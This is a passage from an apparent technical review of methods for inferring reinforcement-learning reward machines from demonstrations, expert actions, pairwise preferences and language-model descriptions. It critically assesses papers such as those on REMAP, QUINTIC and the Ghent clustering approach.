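None of these tests used a physical camera or contact sensor. The errors in Prob-IRM's main tests are the least realistic, because they come at a fixed rate the agent knows in advance. Real errors tend to have lasting causes. The 2022 paper by Li and colleagues mentions a lens covered in slush, glare from the sun and a truck blocking the view of a traffic light, each of which could spoil many readings in a row. A glove with gaps between its contact sensors, like the one in the grasping trials, would also miss the same contact at every reading during a grip.

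The trained detectors in Traffic Light, Kitchen and Colour Matching come closer. Their errors depend on what the agent can see and on what the network has learned, so they persist from one step to the next. Independent updating also failed most clearly in these tasks. But the images are drawings of small grids, and the readings in Colour Matching come from a simulator, so these tests don't cover changing light, motion blur or a worn sensor.

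Both groups also assume a reliable signal during training. Li and colleagues give the agent its true rewards, and training the history model also requires the true machine state. Parac and colleagues assume that the agent knows for certain whether each episode ended in success or failure, and suggest that a person could judge this. That is practical for a few hundred episodes on a robot, but PPO in their experiments collected 32,768 steps before each policy update. This is at least 65 episodes of the coffee task, even if every episode runs to its maximum length, and many more once the agent learns to finish quickly.

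## Machines inferred from demonstrations and observed behaviour

An agent that learns a machine from its own experience needs a reward, or at least a judgement of each episode, from the start of training. A demonstration shows the completed task and the steps that led to it, so it can provide the machine's structure before the agent has succeeded at anything. Camacho and colleagues inferred machines for block tasks from demonstrations, but an engineer first had to code the event detectors. Two groups have since tried to rely less on hand-coding. One, at Ghent University, identifies events directly from the recordings, and the other, at the University of Michigan, infers the machine from an expert's actions.

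### Finding sub-goals in images

In December 2024, Baert and colleagues tested the Ghent method on a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a commercial robot arm. A version of the paper followed at a workshop of the 2025 Reinforcement Learning Conference. The method assumes that the arrangements of blocks that matter appear in more frames of a demonstration than the arrangements in between. It has five steps:

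1. A camera in front of the table records each demonstration as a series of colour images, 256 pixels wide and high.
2. Software crops each image to the tabletop and passes it through ResNet-50, a network already trained on a large collection of labelled photographs. The network turns an image s into a list of numbers, φ(s), and similar images tend to get similar lists.
3. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN groups lists that lie close together and discards isolated ones as noise. It does not need to know the number of groups in advance.
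4. In each cluster, software picks the image nearest to the average as the prototype, sᵢ*. Each prototype gets its own machine state and its own proposition, which is true when ‖φ(s) − φ(sᵢ*)‖ < κ. In other words, the current image has to be within a distance κ of the prototype.
5. Software runs these detectors over the demonstrations and adds an edge to the graph whenever one prototype follows another.

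If one demonstration of building a pyramid places the red block first and another places the green block first, the initial state gets two outgoing edges. The two routes meet again once both blocks are in place. A person can check what each state stands for by looking at its prototype.

The rewards use the same potential as Camacho's but keep the original reward of 1 for finishing, so a perfect episode earns 1 in total instead of 0.

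The table lists the five tasks, with the number of demonstrations and two of the settings that Baert and colleagues tuned for each task.

| Task | Goal | Demonstrations | Similar images needed to form a cluster | Distance threshold κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-2 | stack two blocks in a set order | 1 | 15 | 3.0 |
| Place-2 | put two blocks in set places | 2 | 20 | 1.9 |
| Pyramid-3 | build a pyramid of three blocks | 2 | 30 | 2.3 |
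| Stack-3 | stack three blocks in a set order | 1 | 40 | 3.0 |
| Place-3 | put three blocks in set places | 6 | 110 | 1.9 |

In Stack-3, all 40 similar images had to come from a single demonstration, so any arrangement that stays on the table long enough counts as a sub-goal, whether or not it matters to the task.

Place-3 took six demonstrations, one for each order of the three blocks. A complete graph for five blocks would take at least 30. There are 10 ways to have two blocks in place and 3 choices for the next one, which makes 30 possible third steps, and each demonstration shows only one of them.

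A scripted controller produced the demonstrations, although the paper calls them human. A script repeats its movements closely, so the clusters are probably tighter than they would be with a person's movements.

### How well the simulated arm learned

Baert and colleagues trained the arm with DQN, using a separate Q-function for each machine state, as in QRM. Each action picks up a block at one pixel and puts it down at another, so a single action can complete a sub-goal. The network that chooses where to put the block also receives an overhead image of the next sub-goal, which shows where the block should end up.

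They compared this agent with one that had a hand-built machine. Its detectors took exact block positions from the simulator and counted a sub-goal as reached when the average error was below 5 centimetres. They ran each agent ten times on each task.

The method inferred the correct graph for all five tasks, and the two agents learned at similar rates in most of them. In Stack-3, the agent with the hand-built machine reached a higher reward. In Place-3, the agent with the inferred machine placed the blocks more accurately, but only because two runs with the hand-built machine failed to learn. The researchers conclude that both agents found an optimal policy, which is generous because rewards fluctuated throughout training and were generally lower with three blocks than with two.

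Some of the fluctuation came from errors in moving the arm, which affected both agents. The inferred machine also introduced errors. It sometimes failed to advance after the arm placed a block correctly, because the image was not close enough to the prototype. The agent could then be stuck in the same machine state until the episode ended.

The comparison is good evidence that learned detectors can nearly match exact positions in a tidy simulated scene. Every agent in it had a reward machine, so it provides no evidence that the machine helped the arm.

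An engineer still had to supply a good deal:

- **The view.** Someone chose the camera positions, calibrated the cameras and decided how to crop the images.
- **The settings.** Each task had its own κ and its own two settings for DBSCAN. The threshold has to be low enough that no image matches two prototypes. To tune these numbers, the engineer has to be able to tell a correct machine from a wrong one.
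- **The action.** The agent chose pixels, and an existing routine did the picking and placing.
- **The assumption about sub-goals.** The method finds arrangements that recur or last, so it would miss a step that matters but passes quickly.

The features also describe the whole cropped image rather than individual blocks, so a new object on the table or a change in the light could alter the distance to every prototype. Baert and colleagues suggest representing each object separately to make detection more accurate.

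### Separate objects and a physical arm

Three months earlier, the same group had already treated objects separately, but with measured positions instead of image features. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations as Probabilistic Automata*, Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2024) define a sub-goal by a centre and a radius. In the block tasks, a sub-goal is met when one block is within the radius of the centre. The method runs DBSCAN on each block's coordinates separately, then removes any cluster that includes a starting position.

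In this automaton, each state is the set of sub-goals completed so far, so placing red and then yellow leads to the same state as placing yellow and then red. This makes the automaton quick to build, because it takes only one pass through the demonstrations. A general-purpose method based on logical constraints ran out of time on tasks with more than three sub-goals. Clustering was the slower part of the new method, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of demonstrations.

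The same rule limits which tasks the automaton can represent. Because each sub-goal counts only once, it cannot represent an endless patrol between two places.

The edges carry probabilities instead of rewards. An edge's probability is the number of demonstrations that followed it divided by the number that continued from the state where it starts. If seven out of ten demonstrations start with the red block, the edge for red gets 0.7. The robot takes the most probable edge at each state, and a separate controller carries out the step.

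Baert and colleagues describe this as reproducing the demonstrator's preferred behaviour, but choosing one edge at a time does not always reproduce it. Suppose three demonstrations go red, yellow, green; three go red, green, yellow; and four go yellow, green, red. The most common order starts with yellow, but the robot would start with red because six of the ten demonstrations do.

For the physical trials, a human expert moved wooden blocks while a camera on a Panda arm recorded colour and depth. In one task, the robot had to build two stacks of two blocks. From nine demonstrations, the method learned an automaton that allows all six orders in which each bottom block comes before its top block. When the robot tried to follow the preferred order, the camera could not detect the yellow block needed next. The robot replanned twice and continued with other blocks in the meantime.

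This is a practical advantage over the December method, whose trained policy settled on one route even when the machine contained others. But the paper gives neither the number of trials nor the success rate for the physical arm. The physical tests also required more engineering than the image method did. An engineer wrote the code that located each block by depth and colour, and specified that each sub-goal concerns the position of a single block. Baert and colleagues acknowledge that having to choose these groups of features by hand is a limitation.

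The researchers also ran the method on a simulated drone that visits three places and on a simulated two-jointed arm. The arm's demonstrations alternated between clockwise and anticlockwise tours of four points, and the automaton represented both tours. A policy already trained to reach arbitrary points then carried out the tour.

### What an expert's actions reveal

An observer can tell from a picture that a block task is finished, but a patrol has no final arrangement, and a guard in the hallway looks the same whichever room comes next. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, infer machines for such tasks from the expert's actions. The observer sees the environment's state, the expert's action and which propositions are true, but not the rewards or the machine state.

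The expert knows the machine state and follows a policy π(a | s, u). The observer can only relate the actions to the sequence of propositions so far, σ, which the paper calls a prefix. The *prefix tree policy* gives the probability of each action for every environment state and every prefix that can lead there:

π_PTP(a | s, σ) = π(a | s, δᵤ*(u₀, σ)),

where δᵤ*(u₀, σ) is the state the machine reaches when it starts in u₀ and reads σ.

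An expert in the coffee task might pass through cell (4, 6) twice. Before it has coffee, it usually goes left towards the coffee machine, and on the way back it usually goes down towards the office. Since the expert behaves differently in the same cell, the two prefixes must have led to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair of prefixes a negative example.

An expert can behave the same way in two different machine states, so behaviour can identify a machine only up to a class of *policy-equivalent* machines. Two machines are policy-equivalent if their optimal policies produce the same prefix tree policy in the given environment.

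One of the paper's block tasks shows how widely the members of such a class can differ. If the robot builds two arrangements in the right order, it earns 1 at every step from then on. If it passes through a forbidden arrangement, it earns 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, actions no longer affect the reward, so the expert acts at random and an observer cannot tell from its actions whether it succeeded or failed.

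The true machine for this task has four states, but the method found a three-state machine that explains the behaviour equally well. When the researchers allowed four states, more than 1,000 machines fitted the data. Any of them may be enough to imitate the expert in the same environment, but they could imply different goals for the expert in other environments.

### Searching for the machine

Shehab and colleagues turn the search into a Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problem, which asks whether true-or-false variables can take values that meet a set of conditions. The variable b_ikj is true if proposition k moves the machine from state i to state j. The conditions are:

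- For each machine state and proposition, there is exactly one next state.
- The two prefixes in a negative example never end in the same state.
- Optionally, a proposition that moves the machine into a state cannot move it out again. This suits tasks in which it does not matter how long the agent stays in one place.

The solver starts with a one-state machine and adds states until it finds a solution, so the resulting machine has as few states as possible. An existing inverse reinforcement learning method then searches for rewards that make the expert's policy optimal.

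This last step needs a model of why the expert sometimes varies its actions. Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert maximises

E[ Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ + λH(π(· | sₜ, uₜ))) ],

where H, the entropy, is larger when the policy spreads its choices more evenly, and λ sets how much that counts. Such an expert chooses clearly better actions more often but still tries the others. The graph does not depend on this model. To find it, the method only requires that the expert's action probabilities depend on the environment state and the machine state and on nothing else.

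The researchers tested the search on a grid of 16 cells divided into four rooms, which the agent has to patrol in order. The machine has four states and four propositions, so there are 4¹⁶, or more than four billion, possible sets of transitions. The researchers used action probabilities for prefixes of up to six propositions, and the optional condition about repeated propositions reduced the number of negative examples from 168,341 to 7,264. The solver then found six solutions in 0.81 seconds, all of which are the true graph with its states renamed.

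### How much history is enough

A short record might miss a change in behaviour that appears only later. Shehab and colleagues prove that prefixes of length

|S| × u_max²

are always long enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper limit on the number of machine states. A machine that agrees with all the behaviour up to that length is policy-equivalent to the true one.

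The proof considers the true machine and the learned machine running side by side. Their combined state consists of the environment state and the current state of each machine, so there are at most |S| × u_max² combined states. A longer history must repeat one of them, and cutting out the loop between the repeats gives a shorter history that ends in the same combined state. If the learned machine merged two prefixes that the expert treats differently, it would therefore also merge two such prefixes within the limit, and the solver would already have ruled it out.

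For the patrol task, the limit is 16 × 4² = 256 steps, far more than the six that were enough in practice. In a version with nine cells and a hallway between the rooms, the limit drops to 144, but the researchers used longer prefixes, of length nine, because the agent has to pass through the hallway to reach each room. The proof shows that a finite record is enough in principle, but it is little help in deciding how much to collect.

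### From exact probabilities to recordings

The proof also assumes that the observer knows the expert's exact action probabilities. An observer with only recordings has to estimate them by counting, and two estimates will almost always differ slightly by chance. If the solver treated every difference as a negative example, it would look for far too many machine states.

Shehab and colleagues therefore accept a pair only when chance is an unlikely explanation. Let d be the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of estimated action probabilities, which ranges from 0 to 2. If the recordings contain n₁ visits to the same environment state after one prefix and n₂ after the other, the test requires

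(2^|A| − 2)(e^(−n₁d²/8) + e^(−n₂d²/8)) ≤ α,

where |A| is the number of actions and α is a limit that the user sets.

With 25 actions and α = 0.001, this test needs about 50 visits to the same environment state for each prefix, even if the expert never chooses the same action after one prefix as after the other. If the estimated action probabilities differ by only 0.5 in total, each prefix needs about 800 visits. A person who demonstrates a task six times would therefore give the method no usable pairs of prefixes.

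Some false pairs still remain, so the researchers replace SAT with weighted MAX-SAT. The solver must still produce a valid machine, but it may ignore some negative examples if it cannot satisfy them all.

The researchers measured how the amount of data affected the number of solutions that fitted it, using a task in which a robot builds three block arrangements in order. With 1,000 recorded episodes of 20 steps, there were 24 solutions. With 5,000 episodes there were four, and with a million there were two, both of which were the true graph with different names for the states.

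### A simulated arm with a million recordings

The only continuous test uses Reacher, a standard MuJoCo benchmark with a two-jointed arm that moves in a plane. The arm has to reach a blue, a yellow and a red target in that order. Shehab and colleagues trained the expert with PPO to reach the current target, and the simulator switched to the next one as soon as the arm arrived. They then recorded a million episodes of 160 steps each.

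The SAT method works only with a finite set of environment states. The researchers therefore divided the joint angles into steps of 10 degrees and the joint speeds into steps of 0.25 radians per second, which gave about 17.4 million states. They also limited the expert to 25 combinations of forces.

With α = 0.001, the test produced 1,472 negative examples, of which 1.9 per cent were false. Plain SAT found no machine that satisfied them all. MAX-SAT found two different graphs, each in two versions that differ only in state names. Using the true machine to remove the false examples led to the same two graphs, so one of them is presumably correct, but the recordings were not enough to determine which.

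This is a weaker test of continuous control than it seems, because the researchers adapted the expert to the method. They divided the state space into small regions and, in simulation, computed the expert's action as if the arm were exactly at the centre of its current region. The expert therefore had the same action probabilities on every visit to a region. The counting method requires this, but a person moving an arm would not behave so uniformly.

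The length guarantee does not help here either, because with three machine states it would require prefixes of about 157 million steps, and each recording has only 160. The paper reports only graphs for the arm and does not train a new agent with them.

### Mice looking for water

Shehab and colleagues also applied the method to recordings, published by another team in 2021, of real mice in a dark labyrinth. The labyrinth has 127 locations, one with water, and at each location a mouse can stay, turn left, turn right or reverse. The data consisted of 200 recordings of 22 steps each, from mice with restricted access to water.

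With a limit of two machine states, the method found exactly one graph, in which the mice first head for the water and then, once they have reached it, explore or go home. The researchers note that this agrees with earlier studies of the same behaviour.

The inferred rewards fit much less well. The policy they predict was at a distance of 2.66 from the mice's recorded policy, only about 10 per cent closer than a policy that chooses every action at random (2.97). Allowing a third machine state did not reduce the distance, which was 2.71.

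One reason is that the mice in the data never visited most locations or tried most actions. About 92 per cent of the estimated action probabilities were zero, and the researchers raised these to at least 0.05 so that the calculation would work. They also note that real animals do not exactly fit the assumed model of an expert.

The mouse data therefore support the graph more than the rewards. A change in behaviour after drinking is plausible and easy to detect. But nobody knows the true machine for a mouse, if there is one, and a thirsty animal losing interest in water after drinking is a simple case.

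### Doing without labels

In these tests, the method still received the propositions and a perfect labelling function. The April 2026 sequel from the same group, *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, removes both. It adds SAT variables that assign a label to each environment state, and the solver searches for the labels and the graph together. The limit on the necessary length stays the same.

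In a warehouse task on a grid of 16 cells, the agent repeatedly visits a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. Using only the expert's behaviour, the solver gave the pickup point, the drop-off point and the danger zone separate labels and gave all other cells a common label.

This requires a much larger search. In the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. To reduce the search, the researchers requested only selected information. Their software starts with a set of machines that fit a short record, then looks for two longer histories that about half the machines merge and the rest keep separate. It checks how the expert would act after each history. If the actions would differ, it eliminates all the machines that merge the two histories.

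With these queries, the patrol task needed about 292,000 negative examples and half the computing time. In the warehouse task, all 15 trials with the larger sample of candidate machines found the correct solution by a length of 12, whereas random queries had not done so by a length of 20.

In the experiments, software could look up the expert's exact action probabilities after any history. To estimate those probabilities for a person, someone would have to repeatedly lead them through a chosen sequence of places and watch what they did next. The researchers call the work a foundation rather than a complete practical method, and they demonstrate it only on small grids.

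### Clumsy or inconsistent demonstrators

The Ghent group used a script and a human expert, and the Michigan group used simulated experts and mice, so none of these experiments tested clumsy human demonstrators. The rules of each method still suggest how common human mistakes would affect the results.

| What the demonstrator does | Clustering of sub-goals | Inference from actions |
|---|---|---|
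| Uses several orders | adds alternative routes | spreads the data over more histories |
| Pauses for a long time in the middle of a step | may create a false sub-goal | has little effect if pauses are equally common at every stage |
| Stops before the end | may create a false ending | leaves less data about later stages |
| Makes the same detour every time | may make the detour part of the task | treats the detour as something the expert wants |
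| Changes habits between recordings | changes how common each route is | may create false machine states |

The clustering method treats every demonstration as a success. In the September 2024 version, any state in which a recording ends counts as an acceptable end state, and the robot stops at the first one it reaches. One unfinished recording could therefore make the robot stop early, if the person gave up in a state along the route the robot would take. An engineer could spot the extra end state in the graph, but only if they knew what the task was.

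Random slips are less of a problem because DBSCAN discards positions that occur only briefly, and a block that lands slightly off target still counts if it is within the radius. Larger placement errors would spread the cluster out, and the engineer would have to choose between a radius that misses some successes and one that accepts some failures.

Inference from actions can tolerate an expert who often chooses badly, as long as the expert makes each bad choice with the same probability whenever the same situation and stage recur. It has more trouble with people who differ from one another. Suppose one person always fetches coffee before mail and then takes the left corridor to the office, while another fetches mail first and takes the right corridor. Once they have both items, they are at the same stage of the task, but the solver would give their histories separate machine states because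 different actions follow. MAX-SAT can leave out a few such pairs of histories, but not a consistent difference between two people.

The assumption also fails when a person loses track of the task, because their actions no longer depend on its true stage. With enough recordings, the method might learn a machine that tracks what the person believed they had done.

Even a skilled and consistent demonstrator may give the wrong idea of what matters, because the probabilistic automaton treats the more common order as the preferred one. A person may place the red block first in most recordings only because it is closer to their hand, and would not mind if the robot started with the yellow one.

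## Machines inferred from pairwise preferences

Asking someone to compare two behaviours can reveal preferences that a demonstration leaves unclear. For example, someone who doesn't mind which block the robot places first can watch one run that starts with red and another that starts with yellow, and say that the two are equally good. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) notes that people often find it easier to rank behaviours than to demonstrate an ideal one. The main methods for inferring a reward machine from such answers build on Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*.

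### Learning an automaton by asking questions

In L*, a learner can ask two kinds of question of a teacher who knows the correct automaton. In a membership query, the learner presents one sequence of inputs, and the teacher says whether the automaton accepts it. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete guess at the automaton, and the teacher either confirms it or returns a counterexample, a sequence that the guess gets wrong.

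L* keeps the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for the beginning of a sequence, each column stands for an ending, and each entry is the answer for the two joined together. Two beginnings with different rows must lead to different states, because their answers differ for at least one ending. L* treats beginnings with the same row as one state until it finds a difference.

The table has to meet two conditions before L* can turn it into an automaton:

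- **Closed.** After one more input, every state leads to a row that already belongs to a state. If it doesn't, L* adds the new row as a state.
- **Consistent.** Two beginnings with the same row still have the same row after any further input. If they don't, L* adds a column that separates them.

Answering a membership query for a reward machine would require giving the numerical reward that a sequence earns at its last step. People are usually better at comparing than at giving numbers.

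### Comparisons in place of rewards

Hsiung, Biswas and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries*, replaced the membership query with a preference query. Their algorithm, REMAP, presents two sequences to a teacher, who says which one earns more at its last step or that both earn the same. Since these answers contain no numbers, REMAP fills its table with variables.

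Their worked example uses two inputs, a and b. Suppose b means that the robot is at the office on that step, and a means that it is not. The first arrival earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, and every other step earns 0.

REMAP starts with three sequences, the empty sequence, a, and b. The teacher judges the empty sequence and a to be equal and b to be better. REMAP then merges variables that must be equal (unification), which leaves x for the first two sequences and y for b, with the constraint x < y. No existing state has the value y, so b becomes a second state. REMAP then queries the teacher about ba and bb, and the teacher judges both equal to a.

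| Beginning | Value | Role in the table |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | x | first state |
| b | y | second state |
| a | x | leads to the first state |
| ba | x | leads to the first state |
| bb | x | leads to the first state |

The constraint solver Z3 looks for rewards x and y that satisfy x < y. If the possible rewards are 0 and 1, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1. If they were 0, 1 and 10, there would be three solutions, and the solver could return any of them, because comparisons can determine the order of the rewards but not their size.

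The resulting machine is wrong because it rewards the robot again when the robot leaves the office and comes back. The teacher returns the counterexample bab with its true reward, 0. REMAP adds this sequence and its prefixes to the table and finds an inconsistency. The empty sequence and ba have the same value, but appending b gives y for the empty sequence and x for ba. REMAP therefore adds a column for the suffix b.

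| Beginning | As it is | With b added | Machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty), a | x | y | not yet at the office |
| b | y | x | just arrived |
| ba, bb, bab | x | x | finished |

The table now has three different rows, so the new guess has three states, and the teacher confirms it.

The example also shows that a preference query compares only the rewards for the last step. The correct answer for a and ba is "equal", since the last step earns nothing in either. A person asked which robot did better would probably choose ba, because that robot at least reached the office. To answer correctly, they would have to ignore everything before the last step.

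### What the guarantee requires

If the teacher always answers correctly, REMAP is guaranteed to find the smallest correct machine. For a machine with n states and r possible rewards, it needs at most n + r − 1 equivalence queries, because each wrong guess reveals a missing state or the value of another reward. In the office example the limit is 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and REMAP needed two. The number of preference queries grows at most in proportion to mn² ln(mn²), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

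This guarantee depends on several conditions:

- The possible inputs and rewards form finite lists, which the learner and the teacher both know in advance.
- The teacher can rank all sequences in a single order, with ties, and never contradicts that order.
- The teacher can find an error in any wrong guess and give the exact reward for the counterexample.

The last condition brings back the numerical answers that preference queries were meant to avoid, although only once for each wrong guess.

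Hsiung and colleagues also offer a weaker version, in which the teacher checks each guess on random sequences. For the k-th guess, the teacher needs at least

(1/ε)(ln(1/d) + k ln 2)

sequences. With probability at least 1 − d, the final machine is then wrong on no more than a fraction ε of random sequences. With both limits at 0.05, the teacher needs 74 sequences for the first guess and 199 for the tenth.

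A machine can meet this standard and still be useless. If a task gives a reward only on completion, and random sequences rarely complete it, a one-state machine that always outputs 0 is correct on almost all of them. REMAP could return that machine, and an agent trained on it would learn nothing.

### Fourteen grid tasks and a teacher that made no errors

Hsiung and colleagues tested REMAP on four Office World tasks and ten Craft World tasks. The teacher was a program that answered every question correctly by looking up the answer in the true reward machine.

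With exact equivalence queries, REMAP recovered the correct machine every time. The theorem already guarantees this, so the result mainly confirms that the software works. The version with random checks is more informative. In 100 runs per task, the share of correct machines approached 100 per cent on all 14 tasks as the number of sequences per check rose. A machine counted as correct if it gave the right reward for every sequence in a test set, which ranged from about 35,000 sequences for the simpler tasks to 24.6 million for the hardest.

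They also trained agents with CRM on both the learned and the true machines. The difference in reward shrank to zero as the checks became more thorough, so enough random sequences did rule out useless machines in these tasks.

The number of preference queries was close to 0.2114 N ln N, where N is the number of different sequences in the table. L* would need N membership queries. The formula gives about 1,460 comparisons for 1,000 sequences and about 19,500 for 10,000. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need about four hours for the smaller table and 54 hours for the larger one.

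### Comparing totals

In a second paper, *Learning Quantitative Automata Modulo Theories*, Hsiung, Chaudhuri and Biswas (2024) let the teacher compare whole sequences. Their algorithm, QUINTIC, can learn from comparisons of the sum, discounted sum or product of the values along a sequence, or of the last value alone. A reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the discounted sum, so comparing discounted sums is closer to asking which run went better. In the office example, ba now ties with b and beats a, as a person would expect.

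Comparing totals gives less information about individual steps, however. If run A's total goes from 1 to 3 on its last step and run B's goes from 0 to 1, A's last step earned more. If A's total instead goes from 2 to 3 and B's from 0 to 2, B's last step earned more. Yet the four totals have the same order in both cases, with B's total before the step lowest, A's total before the step tied with B's total after it, and A's total after the step highest.

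QUINTIC therefore has to guess which of the unknown values are equal. It first makes as many of them equal as it can, since that tends to give fewer states, and backtracks if the resulting machine fails. The search tries short chains of guesses before longer ones, and the researchers prove that it is complete and finds a smallest automaton. The "theories" in the title are sets of arithmetic rules that the solver uses to reason about the constraints.

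As in REMAP, the inputs come from a finite list of symbols. The equivalence query is more flexible because the teacher can either return the exact value of a counterexample or say only that the guess was wrong, which would be easier for a person. With this weaker feedback, the solver usually took longer, but the number of guesses did not consistently increase.

Hsiung and colleagues ran each version of QUINTIC 100 times on 25 small automata, and it learned all of them. On average it needed at least as many comparisons as REMAP. For some targets, the solver had to handle more than 1,000 possible equalities at once, and products required slower, non-linear arithmetic. A program again gave all the answers, and none of the targets involved continuous data.

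### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

REMAP and QUINTIC select the queries they make, whereas Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, start from comparisons already collected. They also allow a third answer, that two outcomes are incomparable.

In the main example, a robot bee pollinates tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor most wants it to start with tulips and then pollinate another type of flower. The worst outcome is pollinating no flowers, only daisies or only orchids. Two outcomes fall in between: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating two types but starting with daisies or orchids. The supervisor can't rank these two against each other. Numerical rewards cannot express this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The automaton therefore gives each state a rank and records which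 ranks are better than which, so it is not strictly a reward machine.

Rahmani and Fu's algorithm begins with a tree that has a separate path for every sequence. It then merges states unless a comparison shows they must differ. Deciding whether an automaton of a given size fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. But if the comparisons distinguish all the states and cover all the transitions, the algorithm finds the correct automaton in polynomial time.

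They tested this on random sequences and used a program to supply the comparisons. The table shows how many of ten samples led to the correct automaton.

| Sequences in the sample | Each compared with a third of the sample | Each compared with half of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 3 | 3 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 |
| 400 | 4 | 10 |
| 700 | 9 | 10 |

The computing time was at most 40 seconds, but a person could hardly supply this much data. If each of 200 sequences is compared with 100 others, there are at least 10,000 pairs to judge for a task with only three events. Random sequences may be inefficient, and a method that selected which sequences to compare could need fewer comparisons.

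Mixing types of question can also reduce the work. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, 2025) combines comparisons with questions about whether a sequence is acceptable, and takes into account how much work each requires. The two kinds of answer must agree, so the teacher may never prefer an unacceptable sequence to an acceptable one.

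### Obstacles to asking people about robots

REMAP's queries can contain any sequence of any combination of propositions, including combinations that never occur. This caused problems even in Craft World, where a cell contains at most one item. Six of the ten hand-written machines did not give a single result for two simultaneous events, and Hsiung and colleagues had to add states and transitions before the teacher could use them. In Camacho's kitting task, the 15 detectors have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations of readings. Most are impossible, and a person can't sensibly say whether an impossible combination is better than something else.

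Even when a sequence is possible, the robot may not have learned to produce it yet. Someone could describe it in words or stage it in a simulator, but the person giving preferences would then be judging a description or an animation. If the algorithm's queries were limited to sequences the robot had already performed, the algorithm might be unable to complete its table.

An engineer also has to choose the propositions before the first question. Suppose two runs differ only in whether the robot spills the coffee, and there is no proposition for spilling. REMAP then receives the same sequence for both runs, so it can't learn that one is worse, whatever the person says. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* needs no predefined propositions, but it relies on an expert's action probabilities rather than comparisons. Hagedorn Gaete, Muñoz and colleagues extend L* to automata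 whose transitions test numerical values in *Active Learning of Symbolic Automata over Rational Numbers*, which removes the need for a finite list of inputs. That could help with sensor readings such as position or force, but it would not help much with camera images, for the same reason that box-shaped formulas do not.

Equivalence queries are the hardest part to hand over to a person. The person has to find any mistake in a graph, and someone who could do that reliably could probably have drawn the graph. With random checks, they would have to give rewards for dozens of meaningless sequences per guess. It might be more practical to train the robot on the current guess and let the person object when it does something wrong. This would catch errors that affect the robot's behaviour, but not errors in parts of the machine that the robot never reaches.

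People also contradict themselves, and REMAP doesn't allow for this. If a person answers wrongly 1 per cent of the time, 1,460 comparisons will include about 15 errors, and the chance of having none is less than one in a million. A false "equal" merges two values throughout the table, and a false "better" can create a state that shouldn't exist. Few of these errors would be detected, because REMAP sorts the sequences and skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers. When a contradiction does appear, the solver finds no valid rewards and the algorithm can't continue.

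Hsiung and colleagues leave inconsistent teachers to future work. One remedy would be to let the solver ignore some answers, with a penalty for each one, as Shehab and colleagues did with their false negative examples. In *PALS*, Fishell, Kouteili and colleagues let the source of preferences change during learning, and they correct it when the current guess breaks a safety rule. But their method learns policies rather than reward machines, and it does so for games, such as one where a taxi carries passengers around a grid.

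### Neural rewards from human comparisons

A limited search of arXiv and the web, which covered work from 2026, found no trial that inferred a reward machine from human comparisons on a robot or a continuous-control benchmark. *RLAF* (2025) works in the opposite direction in continuous environments, using a known automaton to generate the preferences from which the agent learns. This requires no human answers, but somebody has to supply the automaton.

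Human comparisons are already in use on such tasks when the reward is a neural network. The network gives each state or short segment of behaviour a number, r. A standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links these numbers to the answers:

P(person prefers s₁ to s₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(s₁) − r(s₂))).

A segment whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. If people prefer the same segment in eight out of ten comparisons of a pair, the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 4, or about 1.4. Contradictory answers therefore reduce the estimated difference, whereas in REMAP they can stop the algorithm or corrupt the machine.

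The segments can come from the robot's own attempts, so nobody has to judge an impossible sequence. The network takes the robot's state or camera images as input and needs no propositions. There is also no equivalence query, but without one the reward is not guaranteed to be correct.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports tests on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated control, and includes results with crowd-sourced human labels. It also uses recordings from five physical WidowX arms doing jobs such as putting a block in a bowl, but the researchers generated each of those preferences by pairing a successful attempt with a failed one. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) trains rewards for robot manipulation from human comparisons. People make these comparisons under a criterion stated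 in ordinary language, according to the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). The survey also lists methods in which a vision-language model makes the comparisons instead of a person.

Human time is also a constraint here. *Residual Reward Models* describes frequently asking people for comparisons as a serious bottleneck in experiments on physical robots. Its method starts with a rough reward from prior knowledge and uses the comparisons only to learn a correction.

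A neural reward also has no built-in record of the task's stage. For example, a network that scores only the robot's current physical state could not learn the reward for HalfCheetah's laps, however many comparisons people made. It would also need the robot's history as an input.

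## Machines written by language models

Demonstrations and comparisons require a person to supply many examples of what they want, whereas describing a task takes a sentence or two. Language models also already contain a good deal of information about keys, doors and tools. In *ARM-FM*, from October 2025, a person describes a task and the model writes all four parts of the reward machine: the propositions, event detectors, graph and rewards. The person sometimes checks the result.

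### From a description to a policy

The method has four steps, and GPT-4o did the writing in most of the tests:

1. A generator receives the description and an image of the environment, and writes a machine as plain text.
2. A critic, which is the same kind of model with a different prompt, looks for faults such as missing events and unreachable states. The generator then revises its draft, and the two repeat this for several rounds. A person can replace the critic in any round.
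3. A similar pair of prompts produces and checks the detectors, which are short Python functions that return true or false.
4. The model also writes an instruction for each machine state u, such as "pick up a blue key". A network turns the instruction into a list of numbers, z_u.

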